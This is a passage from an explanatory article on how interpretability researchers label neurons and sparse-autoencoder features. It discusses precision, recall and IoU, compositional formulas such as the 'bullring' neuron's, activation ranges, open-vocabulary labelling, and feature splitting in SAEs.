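# Short labels for neurons and features: abstraction or lossy summary

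## Units, labels and what would make a label an abstraction

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. While it processes an image or a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these activations to learn how the network gets from input to output. They often start by taking one activation at a time, looking at the inputs that make it large, and writing a short label such as "bullring", "starts with S" or "political leaders". People who read that a model has a feature for political leaders then expect that feature to respond to a leader nobody has tested. Their expectation is sound if the label names something the known cases have in common, but not if it merely shortens a longer and messier account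 of when the feature responds.

### Neurons and SAE features

The simplest thing to label is a neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" on an input when its activation exceeds some threshold. In an image network, a neuron produces an activation for each region of the picture. In a language model, it produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word), based on that token and the text before it.

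Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several apparently unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a vision neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a direction, a particular combination of neurons, and every neuron is part of several combinations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

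Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover such directions. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder E takes a list of activations h and turns it into a longer list z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder D rebuilds h from z: each entry of z has a direction of its own, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the entries. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

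‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries of z, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Counting the non-zero entries would penalize them more directly, but a count has no useful gradient for training. Designers usually also fix each decoder direction at length one, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the directions, without making z sparser.

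Each entry of z is one SAE feature, which many papers call a latent. A variant called Top-k drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Top-k feature can be inactive on an input that suits it because other features scored higher. An inactive feature therefore does not always mean that the concept is absent.

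Labelling works in much the same way for neurons and SAE features, and "unit" will cover both.

### How a unit gets its label

Training doesn't name units, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate a unit and guess what they share. Since an SAE can have millions of features, a language model now does most of the guessing. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded where each feature activated over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token excerpts, with the activating tokens emphasized. They put the cost at 200 dollars per million features. One feature activated in phrases about returning, retreating and circling back, and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

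The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, they often got concise, specific labels that described those examples well but missed the rest of what activated the unit. Examples spread evenly over strong and weak activations could produce labels too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes the two, using up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quartile of the non-zero activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts ten documents on which the feature fires with ten on which it does not.

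A short label is weak evidence that the unit itself is simple, because the labelling procedure usually requires a short label. *Massive Activations* limits the description to one sentence. The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) specifies "one concise, general pattern" in at most 30 words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model grade features together with their descriptions, with the lowest mark for an "unrelated list, grab bag, or unusably broad label" and a warning against broad comma lists. This is a sensible way to select tidy features, but a unit that can only be described accurately with a list is either dropped or given a label neater than its behaviour. People write short labels too. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted just under three words per label on average across 722 SAE features labelled by human experts. Of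 the 70 features that also had a note, 39 had one with a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", which is lost when only the label is passed on.

### What shortening does to a long description

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, show what a fuller description looks like. They took concepts that annotators had marked in images and searched for the combination of them, using OR, AND and NOT, that best matched where a neuron fired. The best match for one neuron was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) first drafts an explanation that keeps every plausible cue, then splits it into single conditions that evidence could refute, and groups these by meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also gives a unit several descriptions when one is not enough.

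Shortening such a description can narrow or widen it. Dropping an alternative from an OR list narrows it. For example, "violin OR guitar" covers fewer pictures than "violin OR guitar OR harp". Dropping a condition from an AND list widens it, as "water" covers more than "water AND NOT blue". Exceptions such as "NOT blue" are conditions of this kind, so leaving them out normally widens a description and never narrows it. A label can therefore be too narrow and too wide at once, as with a neuron labelled "bullring" whose longer formula lists many kinds of sports ground and then excludes a few.

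Someone can shorten a description by replacing its parts with a more general term instead of deleting them, such as "stringed instrument" for "violin OR guitar OR harp". The new phrase also covers unlisted instruments such as cellos and banjos. Like all abstractions, it discards detail, because a reader cannot recover from it which instruments the observer saw. "Mammal" discards the difference between a bat and a whale, but a person who knows only that an animal is a mammal can still predict that it suckles its young. Lost detail counts against a label only when a person needed it to predict when the unit fires, and the label is then a lossy summary.

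### Precision, recall and overlap

Three numbers measure how well a label fits. Let A be the inputs on which the unit fires and C the inputs that are instances of the labelled concept. We treat the unit as a classifier for C.

- Precision = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of firing inputs that are instances of the concept.
- Recall = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires.
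- Intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the inputs in both sets divided by the inputs in either.

Papers that score descriptions often swap the terms "precision" and "recall", because they treat the description as the classifier and the unit's firing as the truth to be predicted. For example, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "recall" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for the share of firing inputs that show the concept, which is precision in the sense above. The swap doesn't change IoU or the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

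Their toy example shows why neither precision nor recall is enough on its own. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. If we treat the neuron as the classifier, the candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
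| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The label "animal" gets perfect precision although it is far too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a very common check measures only precision. In this check, people look at the images that activate the unit most strongly and say whether the label fits them.

The numbers also depend on what counts as firing. Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5 per cent of a vision neuron's activations, while researchers commonly count any activation above zero for an SAE feature. A lower threshold can only raise recall, but it usually lowers precision.

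### A unit that fires on stringed instruments

An invented example shows how a label's fit can differ from its predictive accuracy. Suppose a unit fires on 100 photographs in a collection of 10,000, including 80 of the collection's 120 photographs of stringed instruments. For the label "stringed instrument", precision is 80/100 = 0.80, recall is 80/120 = 0.67 and IoU is 80/140 = 0.57. A more cautious observer writes "violin OR guitar OR harp". That label covers 70 photographs, and the unit fires on 65 of them, so precision is 65/100 = 0.65, recall is 65/70 = 0.93 and IoU is 65/105 = 0.62.

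The list fits better, but it only records what fired the unit, so it implies nothing about cellos. "Stringed instrument" implies that cellos should fire the unit too, and 20 new photographs of cellos can confirm or refute that. If the list were complete, cellos should leave the unit silent, but the counts are already evidence against its being complete. Violins, guitars and harps are all stringed instruments, so the label covers 50 photographs that the list leaves out, and 15 of those fire the unit.

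A rate of 15 in 50 is well below the 65 in 70 for the listed instruments and far above the 20 in 9,880 for photographs with no stringed instrument. The unit should fire for about 19 of the 20 new photographs if cellos behave like violins, guitars and harps, and for about 6 if they behave like the average unlisted instrument. If being a stringed instrument makes no difference for cellos, it will almost certainly fire for none. Twenty photographs are enough to distinguish these outcomes, and no one could have predicted from the IoU scores which to expect.

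The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which predicates can be extended to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* compares two inferences of the same form: one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men there are third sons. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date. The OR list in its definition is not grounds for rejecting "grue", because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen"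 would need the same kind of list to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people project "green" to new cases because it is entrenched, meaning that they have made many predictions with it before. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies the problem to deep learning and traces the human sense of which things resemble each other to what was useful to our ancestors. Networks have a different history, so the familiarity of the phrase "stringed instrument" is a good reason to try it on the unit but is not evidence that the unit follows it.

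### Four tests

Published cases differ in model, method and measure, so comparing them requires a common set of questions. The four below were written for this reference and are not an established standard.

1. Does the label predict cases that nobody listed?
2. Do the exceptions to the label form an ordinary concept, or only an arbitrary list?
3. Does the label tell this unit apart from other units?
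4. Does the model use the labelled cases alike?

Testing whether a label predicts requires cases that were not used to write it, and Oikarinen and colleagues accordingly call for separate data to write a description and to evaluate it. The new cases must also be able to differ from the old ones in the respect that matters. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, for the feature that best covered the tokens beginning with each letter. A rule describing the region they found for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The region also included tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and the SAE had learned something closer to "the letter near the start". Presumably the held-out tokens resembled the ones used to fit the rule more than the full vocabulary did.

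Exceptions matter because low recall has two different causes. The invented unit doesn't fire on 40 of the 120 stringed instruments. Suppose those 40 are all in cases or hanging on shop walls, while someone is playing each of the 80 that activate the unit. Then "stringed instrument that someone is playing" covers exactly those 80 photographs, recall rises to 1.00 and IoU to 0.80. The original label was too broad, and a narrower ordinary concept fixes it. Now suppose instead that the 40 are a few harps, all the sitars and some of the banjos, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 80. Then no ordinary concept fits, only a list. Recall for the original label is 0.67 in both cases, so recall alone can't distinguish them. Something like the second case happens in SAEs through feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on certain instances of its concept because a more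 specific feature covers them.

You can't always tell from a list's words whether it is arbitrary. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the set of annotated concepts had no entry for vertical rails, so the search could not return that short label. But with enough candidate concepts, one will fit any 40 photographs by chance, so a repaired label has to be tested on new cases just as the old one did.

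A label can pass both of these tests and still not identify a particular feature. McCann examined 722 features from two language models, which share 235 distinct labels, and 101 of the features are labelled "plural nouns". Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the label supplies 6.65 on average, which leaves roughly seven candidates. These figures come from one hand-labelled collection with many features from the same conceptual region, so they are not a reliable estimate for features in general. The label "plural nouns" may well be true of all 101 features, but notes restrict some of them to algebra or scientific text, and the label omits this. To test whether a label distinguishes two similar features, McCann proposes collecting texts that activate only one of them and checking whether a judge who has only the label can tell which feature each text activates.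 If the label is equally true of both features, the judge should do no better than chance.

The remaining question is what happens after the unit fires. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting the unit to zero and observing what changes in the output. Suppose ablating the invented unit made a network less likely to classify a scene as a concert hall when the picture showed a violin, but not when it showed a guitar. The network would then be treating the two instruments differently, even if one phrase covered both well. Paulo and colleagues score interventions in a related way, by altering a feature while the model writes and measuring whether the resulting text raises the probability that a second model assigns to the proposed description. They found one feature that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation, so one word is enough to describe its effect,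 but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

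## The "bullring" neuron and its logical formula

Short labels are convenient to test on vision networks because people have already outlined and named the contents of thousands of photographs. A program can compare these outlines with the regions where a neuron fires and choose the name that fits best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this with one-word labels in *Network Dissection*. They merged several annotated collections into one called Broden, which covers more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, colors and types of scene. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but a scene name such as "kitchen" applies to every pixel in the picture.

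For each neuron, they ran the network on every picture and set a threshold that the neuron exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of all locations. They enlarged the neuron's activation map, which is much coarser than the picture, and kept the regions above the threshold. They then computed the IoU between these regions and each concept over the whole collection, and labelled the neuron with the highest-scoring concept. If the score was above 0.04, they called the neuron a detector for that concept. This is a low bar, because at an IoU of 0.04 only one in 25 of the pixels covered by either the neuron's regions or the concept is covered by both.

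To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per neuron with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize places. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones. Part of the gap exists because the automatic labels can only come from Broden. For one neuron in the fourth layer, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit pictures of crosswalks, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the neuron to respond to window blinds too.

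Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are better things to label than mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each neuron with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it afterwards produces the same outputs. Yet the mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. This suggests that most of the original matches are not due to chance, which is a concern when there are over a thousand concepts to choose from.

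### Building a formula

Mu and Andreas kept this threshold and score but allowed formulas in place of single words. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. The layer has 512 neurons, and the search could use 1,105 concepts from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. Joining three different concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT gives about 12 billion possible formulas, so they used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates. The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of the ten to every other concept with each operator, scores the results and again keeps ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length, which was ten concepts for most of their analysis of this network.

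The best one-word label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Using three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and using ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins eight places with OR: bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts, and badminton courts. It then excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, with football fields as an exception.

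It is easy to read too much into such a formula. IoU is I/U, where I and U are the numbers of pixels in the intersection and union. If a new OR term adds f pixels on which the neuron fires and n on which it doesn't, the score becomes (I + f)/(U + n), because the firing pixels were already part of U. This is higher than I/U exactly when f/n > I/U. An exclusion that removes f firing pixels and n others changes the score to (I − f)/(U − n), which is higher exactly when f/n < I/U. At an IoU of 0.17, an OR term therefore raises the score if the neuron fires on more than about one in seven of the pixels it adds, and an exclusion raises it if the neuron fires on a smaller share of the pixels it removes.

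"NOT football field" can therefore raise the score even if the neuron fires on one in eight of the pixels this term removes. That would be 25 times the neuron's average rate, which the threshold fixes at 0.5 per cent. So the neuron may respond to football fields far more than to most things, even though the formula excludes them.

An exclusion also affects only those pixels that the rest of the formula covers. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) show how this can mislead. Beam search produced the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one neuron. The collection has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence of whether the neuron responds to ball pits there, although the formula suggests that it doesn't. Only the flowers overlapped with dining rooms. In unit 106's formula, "NOT football field" presumably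 applies to areas marked "pitch" in pictures of football fields and doesn't affect bullrings or tennis courts.

La Rosa and Gilpin also wrote an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given maximum length. For every partial formula, it computes an upper limit on the score that any extension could reach, and discards the formula if that limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. For formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best one for 9 per cent of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a larger network called DenseNet. The scores barely differed. Where the two methods disagreed on the ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. But in at least about three quarters of the disagreements, the better formula used different concepts. If different words can fit a neuron almost equally well, the exact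 words in any one formula deserve little weight.

### Is unit 106 a sports-field neuron?

"Bullring" is a lossy summary of unit 106. It omits baseball and tennis, so a reader who relied on it would expect the neuron to ignore them. "Sports field" is a better candidate, and the four tests show how far the published evidence supports it.

If the label is an abstraction, the neuron should also respond to sports grounds that the formula doesn't list, such as basketball courts, ice rinks and golf courses. The search could have added any of these three, since they appear in other neurons' formulas, but excluding railings as the last concept improved unit 106's score more. This is weak evidence against the label, because scene names in Broden have an average of 38 pictures each, and a name with so few pictures can't raise the score much even if the neuron fires on all of them. A better test would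 compare the neuron's firing rate on unlisted sports grounds with its rates on listed ones and on everything else, as with the cellos in the invented example. Mu and Andreas don't report these rates.

The two exclusions affect the short label differently. A scene name covers its whole picture, so in a photograph of a baseball stadium, even the seats and handrails count as baseball stadium. Excluding railings probably just corrects for this, and a short label loses nothing by omitting it, since nobody would call a railing a sports field. But a football field is a very common kind of sports field, so omitting that exclusion leads to a wrong or at least exaggerated prediction. "Sports field other than a football field" is short enough to use as a corrected label, but it is unsatisfying because nothing explains why the neuron should treat football differently. Photographs of football fields may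 differ visibly from the others, for example in the camera's distance or the amount of grass, and a label that named this difference might replace both the list and the exception.

The label "bullring" distinguishes unit 106 poorly from other units. The three-concept formula for unit 32 is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", and Mu and Andreas describe its theme as red things, so a photograph of a bullring could excite both neurons for different reasons. "Sports field" would distinguish unit 106 better from unit 32 but less well from unit 16, whose formula includes indoor basketball and badminton courts along with windmills and a fire escape.

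Nobody has reported ablating unit 106, so we don't know whether the network uses the unit in the same way for baseball fields and tennis courts. On this evidence, "sports field" is a reasonable hypothesis about the neuron, with one known exception, but nobody has tested it on new cases.

### The rest of the layer

The layer's average IoU rose from 0.059 for one-word labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas also inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 88 (69 per cent) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic. In 50 of the 88, or 39 per cent of the whole sample, the words in the formula were related, for example different kinds of tower, and so pointed to a more general term. In another 28, the pictures shared something visible although the words were unrelated. The remaining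 10 were what they call specializations, in which a formula narrows a concept by excluding part of it.

The table gives examples from the first neurons in the layer, which Mu and Andreas list to avoid choosing favorable cases. The numbers are IoU scores.

| Unit | Best single word | Best formula with up to three concepts | Theme according to Mu and Andreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | fields of plants |
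| 5 | shelf (0.033) | slum OR toilet OR pantry (0.062) | debris |
| 32 | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) | red things |
| 10 | highway (0.065) | (highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky (0.088) | polysemantic |
| 18 | badlands (0.047) | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine (0.072) | polysemantic |

Unit 7 is the easy case, because "fields of plants" covers the vineyard, the orchard and the corn field, and also implies that rows of lavender or cabbages should excite the neuron. The vertical-rail neuron ("cradle OR autobus OR fire escape") belongs with unit 5, because its pictures look alike even though the words are unrelated. If it responds to rails, it should also fire for prison bars and picket fences, and a picture of a picket fence would test this better than looking again at the cradles.

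Some of these judgments could have gone the other way. Mu and Andreas count unit 10 as polysemantic, with two subjects, mountains and highways, but its longer formula covers highways, field roads and mountain roads, which sounds a lot like "roads through open country". They count unit 2 as coherent, although the theme they give it, "islands/grass/water", is a list. They don't report whether a second person would have sorted the neurons the same way, so the 69 to 31 per cent split is a rough estimate.

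Unit 32 shows a different problem. The vocabulary contained "red", but the search still returned a list of places that tend to be red. The threshold puts general words at a disadvantage. A neuron's mask covers only 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so a concept that covers a larger share c of them can't have an IoU above 0.005/c. If a tenth of all pixels were red, "red" could score at most 0.05, even if every pixel in the mask were red. A formula that lists rare scenes can outscore a general label because the general label also applies to many pixels where the neuron fires less strongly.

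The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes unit 483, is one of the specializations. Its exception, blue, is a property anyone can recognize in a new picture, so a short label can include it. For example, "water that isn't blue" covers both green ponds and brown rivers.

Mu and Andreas also counted how often different neurons received the same description. Of the distinct one-word labels, 42 per cent belonged to a single neuron, compared with 97 per cent of the formulas with up to three concepts. The share of neurons with a unique one-word label was smaller still, because some labels went to many neurons, such as "pool table" to 15 and "house" to 12. An average of 2.61 neurons per label implies about 196 labels for 512 neurons, with only about 82 neurons having a label of their own. But the improvement at three concepts comes partly from formulas that differ only slightly,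 such as "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", both of which a person would probably shorten to "bathroom". McCann's test for telling similar features apart would show whether the longer descriptions distinguish two neurons.

### Editing pictures to change the prediction

The neurons in this layer feed directly into the final classification, so each has a weight for every scene type. A large positive weight means the neuron's firing counts in favor of that type. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons with a large weight and an odd formula, then edited photographs by hand to exploit the formula.

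The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the scene type "swimming hole". Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also fires for ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street changed the prediction to "fire escape". If the pasted object was too small, the prediction didn't change, and the cradle worked less reliably than the igloo across different sizes and positions.

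These edits are the closest thing in the paper to a test on new cases, because the experimenters used the formula to decide what to change and which way the prediction should move. The cradle result also suggests that, through the vertical-rail neuron, a cradle's rails count as evidence for a fire escape in much the same way as a real fire escape does. Pasting in a railed object that isn't in the formula would have tested the label more directly.

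None of this isolates a neuron's effect. An igloo changes many activations at once, and any of them could have changed the prediction. Mu and Andreas tried the same edited pictures on AlexNet and two other networks, and the blue water caused errors in several of the four. The other networks don't contain this particular neuron, so their mistakes suggest that they all learned the same regularity from the training photographs. The igloo caused an error only in the original network, which fits better with an effect of its own neurons, but confirming that would require setting the neuron to zero and pasting the igloo in again. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof in high-stakes cases.

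They obtained similar results with a language network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts here were mostly words and parts of speech. The formula for one neuron requires the word "nobody" in the hypothesis and excludes premises that contain the word "hair", an adverb or a possessive "'s". Its IoU is 0.465, far higher than those of the vision neurons. In one test, the premise described three women preparing a meal, and Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The premise neither implies nor contradicts the new hypothesis, but the network's answer changed to contradiction. The short label "nobody in the hypothesis" was enough to predict this error, even though it omits the three exclusions. They have nothing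 obvious in common and are probably accidents of the 10,000 sentence pairs searched.

### How much of the firing the formulas cover

Even the best vision formulas fit poorly. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested formulas of up to three concepts on a ResNet-18, using the same 0.5 per cent threshold. With the neuron as the classifier, average precision was 0.15 and average recall 0.18, so on average 85 per cent of the area that excites a neuron most strongly lies outside the concepts in its formula.

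Coarse activation maps and scene names that cover whole pictures may explain part of the poor match between neurons and their formulas. A neuron that fired only on the sand of a bullring would have low recall for "bullring", because the name also covers the crowd and the sky. When La Rosa and colleagues counted whole pictures instead of pixels, recall rose to 0.53, but precision stayed at 0.14. So on average, a neuron fires strongly somewhere in many pictures where its formula matches nothing that it fires on. A theme found by reading the formula and looking at the strongest examples may be correct for those examples and still leave most of the firing unexplained.

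The rise in average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is also less impressive than it seems. A search for formulas of up to ten concepts includes every shorter formula, so allowing more length can't lower the best score on the pictures searched. The increase is reported as statistically significant, but that only rules out chance as the explanation. For unit 0, which fires on reception desks and bars, seven more terms raised the IoU from 0.106 to 0.107. Mu and Andreas computed the scores on the same pictures they had searched, and they report no score on held-out pictures. This matters most for rare scenes, where a term chosen because it fit a dozen photographs could easily fail on new ones.

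*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) creates new pictures for such a test by giving a neuron's label to a text-to-image model. It then checks whether the neuron responds more strongly to the generated images than to ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. For 50 neurons near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, labels from the INVERT method scored 0.94 on average. INVERT can build formulas, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept, and they didn't include Mu and Andreas's method in the benchmark. The result supports one-concept labels in late layers, because the labels predicted responses to new images. But the test doesn't reveal labels that are too narrow. Generated bullrings would probably excite unit 106, so "bullring" would get a high score even though the unit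 also responds to baseball fields.

### Weaker activations

All of these labels describe the strongest 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. The results for the ResNet-18 are below, with the neuron again as the classifier. A default label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", is one that the search also returns for untrained networks.

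| Activation range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The best-fitting formulas carry the least information. Weak activations and the colors black, blue and grey all cover large areas, so they overlap even when the neuron has learned nothing about color. A high IoU is therefore poor evidence for a label unless someone has compared it with the score for an untrained network. In a DenseNet layer that can produce negative activations, the default labels appeared mainly in the middle range, where activations are close to zero. This supports La Rosa and colleagues' view that the neuron isn't detecting anything specific in that range.

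Neurons differed in how their responses changed with activation strength. Unit 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. A label such as "street" would suit much of its range, and a label based on its strongest activations would only be too narrow. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths, so a label based on its strongest activations would be wrong about the others. Weaker activations also matter for classification, because La Rosa and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the network uses several of these ranges to make a decision.

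When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, against the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found at the highest activations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because La Rosa and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic unless all five of its labels are related. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31 per cent chance of containing something unrelated, 84 per cent of neurons would be polysemantic, close to the observed figure. The higher figure therefore shows that very few neurons have a short label that is accurate at every strength, but not that weak activations are messier than strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues also describe their counts as subjective. For unit 106, even a well-tested "sports field" label might apply only to the strongest activations.

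### Supplying the missing words

The searches described so far could use only names that annotators had chosen in advance. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type the names instead. A segmentation model, a network that assigns a name to every pixel, marks where each typed concept appears, and the search runs on these marks. The user can look at the result, add or remove names, and search again.

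For the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, formulas based on the model's marks fit slightly better than formulas based on human annotation. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 against 0.070. But the two sets of formulas shared only 56 per cent of their concepts in that range, although both searches used the same initial list of names. For example, one neuron's label changed from "CD player" to "video player". Such a change is harmless if the neuron responds to boxes of electronics in general, and it is a reason to prefer a general label to either specific one. In other cases, the two searches returned unrelated objects that looked alike, because the list had no name for the pattern the objects shared.

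An unsuitable vocabulary can be worse than a missing word. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a network that identifies bird species. Its photographs had no suitable human annotations, so for comparison they ran the older method on ADE20K, whose images include rooms and streets. One of the best-fitting labels for the highest activations was "pool table", an object that the bird photographs don't contain. Its IoU was 0.328, almost twice that of unit 106's ten-concept formula. When they used typed names for species, colors and body parts, and tested on the bird photographs, the average IoU in the top activation range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20K labels. In a study with 100 participants, the new labels averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and the ADE20K labels averaged 1.51.

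They give one example of repairing a label by adding words. The formula for neuron 1 of the scene network was a single ADE20K entry, "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. The pictures seemed to show shops and shop windows, so they added those names, and the new formula included them and scored higher. This is probably the same neuron for which Mu and Andreas's search returned "shop window" in 2020, since their version of the annotations contained that name. Adding a wrong word does little harm because the search drops words that don't improve the fit. But they chose the new words after looking at the neuron's activations, and the search scored them on the same pictures, so the higher score doesn't show that the label would predict the neuron's response to a shop in a new photograph.

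Open vocabulary doesn't yet solve the problem of the vertical rails, because segmentation models mostly learn to find objects. La Rosa and Gilpin say that visual patterns will need better models. "Sports field" is an easier concept, and the method could test it directly on unit 106, though nobody seems to have done this. A user could enter the phrase, exclude the areas that belong to the eight listed places or to football fields, and measure how often the neuron fires on the rest.

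## How feature splitting turns one label into several

A vision network's design fixes its number of neurons, but the researcher who trains an SAE chooses its number of features, and this choice affects what the labels describe. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, they often find that several narrower features have replaced a broad one and cover the same inputs. They call this feature splitting. A label that suited the broad feature may suit none of the narrower ones, even though the model under study hasn't changed.

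### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and two other symbols. Bricken and colleagues found features for it when they trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model. In the SAE with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string, so "base64" looked like a complete label. In the SAE with 4,096 features, three features together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed its response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Its strongest examples, unlike those of the other two, contained base64 that encodes readable text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more for base64.

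The old label was accurate, but it left out a difference in what the model predicts next. The letter feature and the digit feature raise the probability of largely the same tokens, but the digit feature raises the probability of digit tokens much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would put two neighboring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is unlikely to come before another digit. The short label is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a passage contains base64, but it omits information that would help predict the model's output.

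The label "base64" is also too broad for any one feature of the larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues introduce the letter feature as a base64 feature, but it doesn't fire on single digits such as 2 and 7 inside base64 strings.

### Why the extra features tend to be narrow

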